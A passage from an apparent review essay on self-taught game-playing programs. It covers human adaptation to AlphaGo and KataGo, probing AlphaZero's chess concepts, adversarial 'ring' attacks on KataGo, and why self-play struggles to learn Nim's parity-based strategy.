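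The games that shocked professionals most were played by AlphaGo Master, which had also started from human games. After losing to it, the grandmaster Gu Li wrote that it had "completely subverted the control and judgment of us Go players" (Fortune, 2017). According to Gobet and Sala's *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (2019), Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, concluded that computers had shown humans to be "completely wrong". AlphaGo Zero, which did not start from human games, supports a milder verdict on human play, since it arrived at many of the same openings.

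Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program whose training penalised it for departing from human play, is another example. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player whose account appears in Dharna and colleagues, recalls that it played Germany, traditionally an army power, mainly with fleets. In one game as England it abandoned its entire homeland, the kind of risk experienced players avoid, but later recaptured it and finished in an extremely strong position.

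None of these cases proves that human data did no harm, because the record contains only the moves the programs found. Starting from human data may have kept them from finding others.

### Backgammon, chess and poker

Self-play changed expert opinion long before AlphaGo. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM developed TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. With an opening dice roll such as 4-1, experts had usually used the 1 to "slot", leaving a piece alone on a valuable point in the hope of covering it next turn. TD-Gammon favoured splitting its two rearmost pieces, a less risky move. Sutton and Andrew Barto report in their textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, that the best players adopted the program's choices in certain openings after seeing its success and analysing the positions further.

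Backgammon players could check TD-Gammon's advice by playing out a position thousands of times with different dice and comparing the results, instead of relying on the program's reputation. TD-Gammon had learned without a record of human games, but Silver and colleagues point out that it and other early self-play programs received handcrafted features, so people had already chosen some of the programs' inputs.

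The grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan studied AlphaZero's chess style for their book *Game Changer* (2019). They describe how it gives up pawns and pieces to keep its other pieces active for a long time, advances its rook's pawn towards the enemy king, and gives high priority to restricting that king. Beginners learn the strategic convention that a knight is worth about three pawns, and older chess programs contained such values as fixed numbers. AlphaZero received no such numbers and often played as if they mattered less than people had thought.

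However, attacking players have sacrificed pieces for activity since the nineteenth century, so AlphaZero did more to change opinions about when such sacrifices work than to introduce the idea. The book also relies on experts' interpretations of individual games, which can identify a style but not measure how unusual it is.

A program can surprise a grandmaster without being self-taught. Gobet and Sala recall the second game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue, in which the computer built a positional advantage and then denied him any counterplay. Kasparov was so astonished that he accused IBM of cheating and stood by the accusation for nearly 20 years. Deep Blue relied on chess knowledge that its programmers and grandmaster advisers had put in.

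Poker offers a clearer example of a rejected idea. Libratus, which beat leading professionals in 2017, sometimes bet many times the money already in the pot. Its co-creator Noam Brown recalls, in Dharna and colleagues' collection, that strong players had ignored such "overbets" because they associated them with bad players. Bad players did make huge bets at the wrong times and with the wrong hands, which led experts to reject the bet itself instead of its misuse. Overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games.

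### How professionals changed

The largest study of what Go players did next is by Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*. They examined more than 5.8 million moves by professionals from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own preferred alternative and estimated the chance of winning after each. The quality score is

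100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the human move),

with both rates in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 52 per cent chance of winning and the player's gives 49, the player scores 97.

The quality of play changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply. To measure novelty, Shin and colleagues found the first move in each game that produced a sequence absent from all earlier games in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game with its first new sequence at move 10 scores 50. The score normally falls as the database grows, but it jumped after 2016–17 because players had begun to depart from earlier games at earlier moves.

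Shin and colleagues also compared the quality of moves before and after strong programs arrived, allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Moves that were not novel improved by about 0.60 percentage points, and novel ones by about 1.11. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a gain of 0.60 per move adds up to roughly 18 percentage points by KataGo's estimate. Novel moves had been 0.61 percentage points worse than others on average before the programs arrived, and they were still about 0.09 points worse afterwards.

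Shin and colleagues tested whether players had simply memorised what programs recommended. About 40 per cent of human moves matched KataGo's choice, but quality also rose among the other 60 per cent. It rose in moves 21 to 50, when nearly every game has reached a position new to both players, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. The researchers then added to the database 600,000 moves from games between programs, dated just before the change. If players had been copying novelties from such games, many of their moves would no longer have counted as new, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

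These tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out a good deal of copying, because a player may have learned KataGo's second choice or another program's first choice. KataGo also belongs to the same family of programs that players were studying, so the quality score partly measures how far players had adopted the way those programs evaluate moves.

### What caused the change

The timing is consistent with programs having improved human play, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish that they did. Shin and colleagues compare the same players over time, so stronger newcomers don't explain the improvement. They leave open whether programs led players to try new moves and whether those moves improved their decisions. Cause and effect could be reversed in the second step, since players who understood the game better might have become more willing to experiment.

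Better evidence comes from comparing players with and without access to the programs. *Computers and chess masters* summarises an earlier study by Shin and colleagues of Go players in the Korean army, who could not use an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. They did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This suggests that the programs contributed to the improvement, although military service might also have left the soldiers less time for ordinary practice.

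According to the same review, Choi and colleagues found that move quality stayed fairly stable until a free engine based on deep learning appeared in early 2017. Move quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more. The timing suggests that having a program to practise with mattered more than watching AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol a year earlier.

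The human record also provides only limited evidence about learning without human data. The free engine came out months before DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, so the improvement began before players could have used programs built on that method. Players later studied games and advice from programs trained with and without human data. The studies measure the effect of strong programs, and no one has separated out the effect of those that started from random play.

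Cheating may also have inflated the later figures, since moves supplied by a program would count as human improvement. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) mentions reports of players using programs during professional Go matches, a greater risk when the pandemic moved many games online. Cheating cannot, however, explain a rise that began in 2017.

### More novelty and less variety

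In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed the first two moves of 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, using the same database as Shin and colleagues. Opening variety surged in the early twentieth century, shrank during the Cold War and has declined again recently. Beheim found that programs caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in the distribution of opening moves, which he takes as a sign of incremental change and of convergence between people and machines.

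Novelty can rise while play becomes less varied, because a new sequence counts as novel only the first time someone plays it. If a hundred professionals then adopt it and abandon three older ones, the novelty has made play less varied. The two studies also cover different parts of the game. Players usually take the empty corners before invading one, so the 3-3 invasion rarely comes in the first two moves. Beheim's measure would therefore miss even a large change in how often professionals play it.

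The loss of variety may also have causes other than programs. Beheim finds that professional Go used to consist of many small groups of players who mostly played one another, and now consists of a few large ones. Ideas spread faster in large groups, and local styles are less likely to survive. Players have also dropped a convention on a human's authority. In 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable record of wins. It vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

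## Inspecting the networks: concepts shared with humans and concepts they lacked

Two players can choose the same move for different reasons, so records of play are only indirect evidence of the concepts the players used. Researchers have therefore looked inside AlphaZero's chess network for concepts people already have and for concepts they lack.

### How a linear probe works

When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, each of the 20 layers in its main body produces 16,384 numbers, called activations. These are not labelled with concepts such as "king safety". A linear probe is a simple formula used to try to recover such a concept from one layer's activations.

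The researchers first need a definition of the concept that a computer can apply. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, took many of theirs from Stockfish's functions for scoring king safety, threats and other features of a position. They added 116 definitions of their own. For each concept and layer, they then trained a formula of the form

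g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

on up to 100,000 positions from human games. Here the z's are activations, and training chooses the weights w and the constant b so that g(z) comes as close as possible to Stockfish's score. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero. AlphaZero's network stays exactly as it was.

The researchers then tested the formula on 30,000 other positions. A score of 1 means the formula predicts the concept perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than always guessing the average. They repeated this for copies of the network saved at different stages of training, which showed when each concept became readable and in which layer.

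The arrangement of the pieces already determines how safe a king is, so the network cannot add information about it. In a 2021 preprint of the same study, McGrath and colleagues compare this to scrambling an image's pixels, which preserves the information but makes the image much harder for people to understand. A good probe score means the network has rearranged the information so that a weighted sum can extract it.

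### What a successful probe does not prove

A probe may detect a feature that correlates with the concept rather than the concept itself. If unsafe kings usually have missing pawns in front of them, a formula that detects missing pawns will predict king safety quite well. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) demonstrates this problem in a network that lacked a concept but represented a correlated feature. The stronger the correlation, the more accurately the probe predicted the concept the network lacked.

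The network may also contain a concept without using it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network that adds three numbers, i, j and k. One of its internal values is i + j and another is k, and a probe can read both perfectly. But the output depends only on a third value, i + j + k, so deleting the first two would change nothing. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) concludes that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses.

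A more direct test is to alter the activations and see whether the network chooses a different move. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) applies one such method, activation patching, to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered version of it, then copy activations from one run into the other. McGrath and colleagues did not intervene in this way, and they say their method measures only correlation.

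*Excess Separability* (2026) treats a failed linear probe as weak evidence that a network lacks a concept, because the concept may be present in a form that no weighted sum can extract. More flexible probes can extract more, but Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that their accuracy may come from what the probe has memorised instead of from the network.

A probe can test only for concepts that someone has already defined, which is its most important limit for the question of human data. McGrath and colleagues tested concepts that people had defined, on positions from human games. Their scores can show what AlphaZero's network shares with people, but not how much of its knowledge people lack.

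### Human concepts without human games

The network's concepts overlapped heavily with those of humans. The preprint reports that probes predicted Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with a score above 0.75 from the tenth layer onwards, once the network had completed 64,000 of its million training steps. Probes also detected whether a player could capture the opposing queen and whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move. Detecting a checkmate threat requires looking one move ahead, so the network seems to do a little lookahead before the search begins.

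Most concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the way through training, and then quickly became readable. McGrath and colleagues also tried to predict AlphaZero's evaluations from the human concepts. Material (the value of the pieces each side has) and space were the first to help, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to help only after 8,000 steps and became important from about 32,000.

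When AlphaZero's evaluations were fitted using piece counts alone, the resulting piece values were close to the conventional ones. AlphaZero's sacrifices don't contradict this, because the fitted values are averages over many positions. Late in training, however, Stockfish's more elaborate material score became harder to predict from the network's later layers. AlphaZero may have developed a different way of judging material, or it may have stored the same information in a more complicated form.

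Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the study's authors, examined games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the other results. He found that the version from 16,000 training steps evaluated material only crudely. It lost all 100 games to the version from 32,000 steps. The version from 64,000 steps stood out mainly for how well it handled king safety. His account matches the order of learning that the evaluations suggested.

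### Different routes through the openings

AlphaZero's choice of openings did not follow human history. White has 20 legal first moves, and an untrained network gives them roughly equal probability. McGrath and colleagues measured this variety as entropy, which is 4.32 bits (log₂ 20) when all 20 moves are equally likely. After a million training steps, the entropy had fallen to 2.86 bits, equivalent to an equal choice among about seven moves.

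Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, about as varied as a choice among three or four equally popular moves. The comparison is rough because the human figures count moves that experts played, while AlphaZero's figures use the network's recommendations before search and include early training, when it was still weak.

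AlphaZero also learned different preferences in different training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black can reply with the Berlin Defence, which brings out a knight, or with a pawn move that attacks White's bishop. Two runs gave the Berlin a probability of about 90 per cent, while two others gave it less than 8 per cent and strongly favoured the pawn move. People had considered the Berlin slightly inferior for many years until Kramnik championed it. Many experts now consider the two replies equally good.

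The human concepts were more stable. In the preprint, they developed in a second training run much as they had in the first. This suggests that concepts such as material and king safety reflect the structure of chess, while a strong preference for one of two good openings can be an accident of training.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's own plans to look beyond a list of human concepts. They took positions from its games in which two versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves. The stronger version had probably learned how to handle such positions late in training.

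For each position, the search supplied the line of play AlphaZero preferred and others it considered and rejected. The researchers looked for a concept vector v, a list of weights with as few non-zero entries as possible, that made the weighted sum v · z higher along the preferred line than along the rejected ones. For example, if the preferred line made White's pieces more active, v might measure activity. For plans meant to prevent something, they reversed the comparison.

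This produced many vectors, some of which represented familiar ideas or fitted only a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could be taught to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Students trained on a concept's examples improved faster on that concept than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts.

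The remaining concepts went through a test of novelty. The researchers fed positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games into its network, and found the main directions in which the activations varied in each set. They then tried to rebuild v from an equal number of directions from each:

novelty = error using human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

A concept passed the second test only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error regardless of how many directions were used. This test removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 original vectors passed both tests.

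A broader comparison also suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something that human games lacked. In one late layer, the activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 per cent. In the raw positions, by contrast, the human games varied in slightly more directions.

The novelty test compares positions that occurred in games, not ideas that players had considered. A plan that grandmasters understand but seldom get a chance to use could therefore pass as novel. The teachability test favours concepts that another chess network can learn from a few examples, so it would tend to discard any AlphaZero concepts that are much harder to teach, along with the useless ones.

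### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on the chess site Lichess. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, but without names or descriptions of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose AlphaZero's move.

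| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have succeeded by memorising answers.

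Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and they call the gain statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and they rose for eight concepts and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. If each concept counts as one observation, the standard error should be at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but four players are too few to support a general conclusion, and Schut and colleagues describe the result as only a proof of concept.

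The experiment also had no control group. The student networks had been compared with others that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmasters studied random positions. The players may therefore have learned to expect strange moves instead of learning the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think such experienced players are less susceptible to this effect because they routinely look for unobvious ideas.

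### A new space or a better description

One puzzle shows how hard it is to say what the players lacked. The grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked a knight with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and is better, but would be lost if Black's pawn were still on its old square.

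On one reading, AlphaZero has a new conceptual space for chess. Its plan links a small provocation to a distant sacrifice, which human principles discourage, and the grandmasters described some of its ideas as "something new" and "not natural". If players have learned not to consider such plans, a concept that leads them to do so changes what they can think of, even though every move was already legal.

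On the other reading, AlphaZero has a better description of a space that the rules fixed. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero* suggests that the grandmasters may have known the relevant concepts but missed a critical move because they calculate less well than the program. Schut and colleagues found links between this concept and the human concepts of space and recapture, and they acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what its examples have in common.

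An experiment could test whether grandmasters miss AlphaZero's plans because they lack a concept or because they don't calculate well enough. Researchers could give them more time and a program that checks any line they propose but suggests none of its own. If the players then found the plans, they already had the ideas and needed only help with calculation. If they proposed the plans only after studying the concept, and a group that studied random AlphaZero positions improved less, the case for a new conceptual space would be stronger. It would be stronger still if no combination of human concepts could reproduce the concept vector or predict when the plan works.

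The existing evidence fits the fixed-space reading better. People could begin to use the concepts that survived after seeing four examples of each, and the descriptions available so far rely on familiar chess ideas. Those descriptions are weak evidence, though, because any account in ordinary language will make a new concept resemble old ones, as Schut and colleagues point out.

As of October 2026, no one seems to have repeated the grandmaster experiment, but related work has continued. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) judge an explanation of a move by whether the idea it describes carries over to new positions. Language models do poorly when asked directly, but their scores nearly triple, on average, with a method that looks for properties present in one continuation and absent from another. The method also works in Go, draughts and shogi. Its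 success suggests that ordinary language can describe more of what strong programs do than people had put into words, though the method would miss any concept that language cannot express.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues tested only standard chess. It examines another network, rated 2,750 in the standard game, that falls to near amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. AlphaZero's concepts might be equally narrow. A concept that still helped players in Chess960 would have to capture more than patterns that arise from the usual starting position.

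Neither AlphaZero study compared its network with one of the same design that had learned from human games. McGrath and colleagues could still show that human concepts arise without human data, because AlphaZero had none. But Schut and colleagues could not show that the new concepts depended on excluding human data. If a network that started from human games and continued with self-play developed the same concepts, they would be due to self-play and search rather than to the lack of human data.

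## Stress tests: hostile opponents, changed rules and the game of Nim

Most of what we know about self-taught programs comes from positions that strong players tend to reach, but the rules of chess and Go allow vastly more. A program may understand the whole game or only the kinds of positions that arise in its own games, and it is hard to tell which from ordinary matches. Researchers have therefore trained opponents to look for weaknesses, tested programs on a game whose perfect moves are known, and changed the rules.

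### An opponent that trains against one program

KataGo, the program that Shin and colleagues used to score professionals' moves, learned Go through self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs solely to beat it. Each attacker started with a random network and learned by much the same method as KataGo, but played all its games against frozen copies of KataGo. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player would never beat KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with an early version and moved to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

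The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. It secured one corner, left stones scattered through KataGo's much larger territory, and waited for KataGo to pass. Tromp-Taylor scoring counts dead stones as alive, so the attacker won on points in games that human players would have awarded to KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the attacker won 99.9 per cent of games. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games.

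The second attacker found a weakness in KataGo's ability at the game itself. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. The table shows the attacker's results as KataGo searched more. The restriction on passing applied to KataGo only in the first two rows.

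| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. More search helps, but not enough to be a practical defence.

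The attacker is a poor Go player and loses to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. But people can learn its ring attack. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on the KGS server more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. Other people have used the same attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai, so the weakness isn't limited to one program's training.

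### Self-play has a training distribution too

Self-play can fail to expose this weakness, even though each copy of the program is trying to beat the other, because both copies share it. If neither detects that a ring is in danger, neither tries to capture it, and the mistake goes unpunished even when a ring appears.

Rings may also be rare. Write d(s) for how often position s occurs when the program plays itself. Training reduces roughly

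Σ_s d(s) · error(s),

the average error over the program's own games. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one self-play game in a million. Misjudging it adds almost nothing to this average, so training does little to correct the mistake. An attacker changes the frequencies. It can make the ring appear in nearly every game, and the program then loses nearly every game.

A program trained without human records is therefore still influenced by its training distribution, which is shaped by the program's own play instead of human habits. It is unclear whether the absence of human games made the ring attack possible. Nobody seems to have attacked two otherwise identical programs, one of which started from human games, and rings of this kind may be rare in human records as well.

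Wang and colleagues accept that every Go player, human or machine, must have blind spots, because perfect play is out of reach. But the program they attacked stayed the same from game to game, while a professional who lost a huge group this way would presumably be more careful next time.

To train KataGo to resist the ring attack, its developers began in December 2022 to start 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the attack was already under way. The original attacker won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023 that used only 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the attacker won 47 per cent of its games against the same version, even though that version now used 4,096 simulations per move.

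*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports further attacks on KataGo. A new attacker won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version. KataGo's developer then added more examples to the training, but another attacker won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo ran 65,536 simulations per move. The new rings had different shapes, all of which people can handle easily. KataGo had learned to avoid particular traps without fully learning the principle behind them. The defences did make attacks require more computation, and Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make them impractical.

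The evidence from Dota 2, where OpenAI's program also learned by self-play, is weaker. Canaan and colleagues report that the program won 99.4 per cent of its competitive games during four days of public play, but that one team beat it ten times in a row.

### Nim and its perfect strategy

The perfect moves in Nim are known, so researchers can measure how much of the game a program has learned. In Go, where nobody knows the perfect moves, they can find a program's mistakes but can't measure this. Nim's two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

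The perfect strategy depends on the nim-sum, which is calculated from the heap sizes written in binary. The nim-sum has a 1 in each column where an odd number of heaps have a 1, and a 0 in every other column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. Two heaps have a 1 in the first column, one in the second and two in the third, so the nim-sum is 010, or 2.

A player who faces a nim-sum of zero loses against perfect play. Any move changes exactly one heap, and therefore at least one column, so the nim-sum is no longer zero. The opponent can then always restore it to zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, for example, the only winning move is to cut the 3 to 1. The heaps are then 001, 100 and 101 in binary, and every column contains an even number of 1s.

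Zhou and Riis (2022) built an AlphaZero-style program for Nim. Their paper, *Impartial Games*, distinguishes a champion, who wins from the normal starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every position that can arise. Suppose a board has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking the heap of two, because every move after that takes a single counter and no choice can change the result. A program can therefore become champion of this board by memorising one move. To be an expert, it must also find the best move when some of the single counters are gone and the heap of two is still there. That move depends on whether the number of single counters left is odd or even.

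### Five, six and seven heaps

Zhou and Riis trained separate programs on boards with five, six and seven heaps. The five-heap board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters. The six-heap board added a heap of 11, and the seven-heap board added another of 13. The programs used 50, 60 and 100 simulations per move, respectively.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy | Policy network |
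|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% | Well above random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Above 60% | Advantage shrinks |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Almost the same as random |

The seven-heap program got better at beating earlier versions of itself for about 420 rounds of training, although its networks could barely distinguish good positions from bad ones. Riis says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

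The 90 per cent on five heaps is no better than a network would score by calling every position a win. Whatever the first four heaps contain, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, so only 10 per cent of positions are lost for the player to move. On seven heaps, calling every position a win would be right about 94 per cent of the time if all positions were equally likely, so 50 per cent is far worse.

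Self-play probably explains this odd result. Because the players alternate, about half of the positions the network trains on count as wins and half as losses. A network that learns nothing from them has no bias toward either answer. Positions from self-play can thus be a poor guide to the whole space of positions, even when that space is small.

Two positions show how narrow the program's knowledge was. On the five-heap starting board, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, taking the whole heap of nine. If the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of seven, the only winning reply is to take seven from the heap of nine, but the network gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight. After more than four million simulations, the search had tried the winning reply only about nine times. In the program's own games, the first move would usually have removed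 the heap of nine, so the program had probably seen few positions like this one.

On the seven-heap starting board, the policy network spread its probability almost evenly, and the value network rated every move close to even. More than four million simulations found none of the winning moves. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven counters from the heap of nine as one of the three, but the nim-sum calls for taking three.)

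### Why parity is hard to learn

Each digit of the nim-sum is a parity, which depends on whether a count is odd or even. Hiding one digit of the input can make the rest uninformative, because changing that digit reverses the answer, whereas a partial view of a Go board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. A network that has learned part of the parity rule may therefore predict no better than one that has learned none of it.

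This matters because training relies on the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each adjustable value would reduce the error. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarises a proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about networks that must learn the parity of a particular selection of digits in random strings of n digits. The gradient is almost the same whichever selection is the right one, and its variance across selections shrinks in proportion to 1/2ⁿ. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' experiments, a standard network did no better than guessing once the strings reached 30 digits.

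Self-play adds to this problem by mislabeling some positions. If a player is losing but wins after the opponent blunders, training labels all of that player's positions as wins. These errors tend to average out in Go, because a mislabeled position still resembles many correctly labeled ones. They are less likely to average out in Nim, where positions that differ by one counter can have opposite results.

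To measure the effect, Zhou and Riis left out the game and trained a network directly to say whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads its input one item at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The strings included many easy ones with few 1s, as games of Nim do. Some labels were wrong, and their share fell as the network improved, to imitate self-play at its best. With a starting share ρ₀ and an accuracy x above one half, the share was

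ρ = 2ρ₀(1 − x).

If 40 per cent of the labels were wrong at first, 20 per cent would be wrong once the network reached 75 per cent accuracy. The network could learn parity for strings of length 20 even when 45 per cent of the labels were wrong at the start, but for strings of length 100, more than about 5 per cent could prevent it from learning. The experiment separates the effect of wrong labels from the problems of exploring a game, although in real self-play the wrong labels come from particular blunders and may do more or less harm.

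### Is the network or the method at fault?

In the first of two more controls on the five-heap board, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables that had a separate entry for every position. The tables reached about 80 per cent accuracy, and the policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network. Self-play and search could therefore find many of the right moves when the program didn't have to generalise. But the value table did no better than the value network, and lookup tables don't work on boards with too many positions to visit.

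In the second control, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is to take one counter at a time, which saves as many future turns as possible, and the networks learned it within ten rounds. Zhou and Riis conclude that parity caused the networks' difficulty with ordinary Nim. The result supports this conclusion, but the new game is also much easier in other ways, since the same simple strategy works in every position.

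Their results fit better with a failure to learn the rule from self-play examples than with an inability to represent it. They call the problem a "representational bottleneck", but their program used an LSTM, and they accept that such a network can in theory represent parity perfectly.

Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, proves that a restricted type of network with a fixed number of layers cannot compute parity on boards of every size. A recurrent network can avoid this limit by reading one heap at a time and updating a running nim-sum. A network can also avoid it if it sees the previous position. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 3. Because the old nim-sum was zero, the new one depends only on the heap that changed. It is the nim-sum of 5 and 3 (101 and 011 in binary), which is 110, or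 6. The player can restore zero by cutting the 4 to 2.

Riis tested this idea on boards with 20 heaps, using a million examples of correct replies. A network that saw only the current position did poorly, while one that also saw the previous position learned to reply well. This method works only after a player has reached a nim-sum of zero, so it doesn't give the first winning move from an arbitrary position. Riis also says he has not shown that a program could discover the strategy through self-play.

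Kong, Ram and Yu found in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* that AlphaZero played Chomp, a relative of Nim, strongly but not perfectly, even when it could see previous positions. It also failed to play perfectly in Connect Four, where each player has pieces of a different colour. The program improved when the researchers added training on correct moves from a solver, and it then made no mistakes in the full games they tested on a 10×11 Chomp board. The network could thus learn to play perfectly, but it needed information that its own games had not provided.

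### What Nim says about creativity

A network's failure to play Nim perfectly is weak evidence that it lacks creativity, because a lookup table with the right move for every position would play perfectly without being creative. The failure also doesn't show that the program needed human games, since Riis's one-position network did poorly even with a million examples of perfect replies. It does show that self-play can fail to master a game with simple rules and a clear winner.

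The more interesting comparison is with Charles Bouton, the mathematician who published the complete theory of Nim in 1901. The rules already determined which positions were winning, so in one sense he only explored. But he identified those positions by writing the heap sizes in binary, and the rules don't involve binary numbers. Zhou and Riis suggest giving programs actions outside the game, such as writing out a calculation or forming a conjecture. Their Nim program could only remove counters and adjust its networks, so it had no way to write down a general rule and test it.

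### New rules for chess

Changing the rules tests whether a program's knowledge still applies outside the game it trained on. Canaan and colleagues repeat Marcus's objection that AlphaZero can't handle variations of a game without further training. Someone who knows chess can immediately play a reasonable game under rules that forbid castling, even if some of their opening knowledge no longer applies.

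In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev and colleagues (2020) made use of the need to retrain by training AlphaZero separately on nine slightly altered versions of chess. One version banned castling and another delayed it. Five changed how pawns move, for example by letting them advance two squares at any time or move sideways. Another let players capture their own pieces, and the last counted stalemate as a win instead of a draw.

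The programs' games gave an idea of how strong players might approach each variant. Without castling, kings stayed exposed for longer and play became sharper. Faster pawns were worth more relative to the other pieces because they could threaten to promote from further away. Counting stalemate as a win made little difference to how often games were drawn. Kramnik, who took part in the study and had promoted chess without castling, had expected a larger effect.

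Learning without human data was essential because most of these variants had no large record of expert games for a program to imitate. Self-play could quickly show how a new rule changes a game, whereas chess players have taken centuries to work out the consequences of the existing rules.

But people transformed the game by changing its constitutive rules, and decided that a good variant should produce fewer draws, balanced chances and attractive play. In Wiggins's terms, they changed R, while AlphaZero developed a new T for each game. A program could also propose rule changes, as systems that generate their own tasks do in other settings, but it would still need a standard for choosing among them.

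The ring attack on KataGo is also a reason to be cautious about the conclusions on these variants. AlphaZero played both sides of each game, so both players had the same habits and blind spots. If a new rule gave one side a strong plan that neither copy found, the variant would look balanced until people started to play it.

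## Experiments on language models: can reinforcement learning go beyond the base model?

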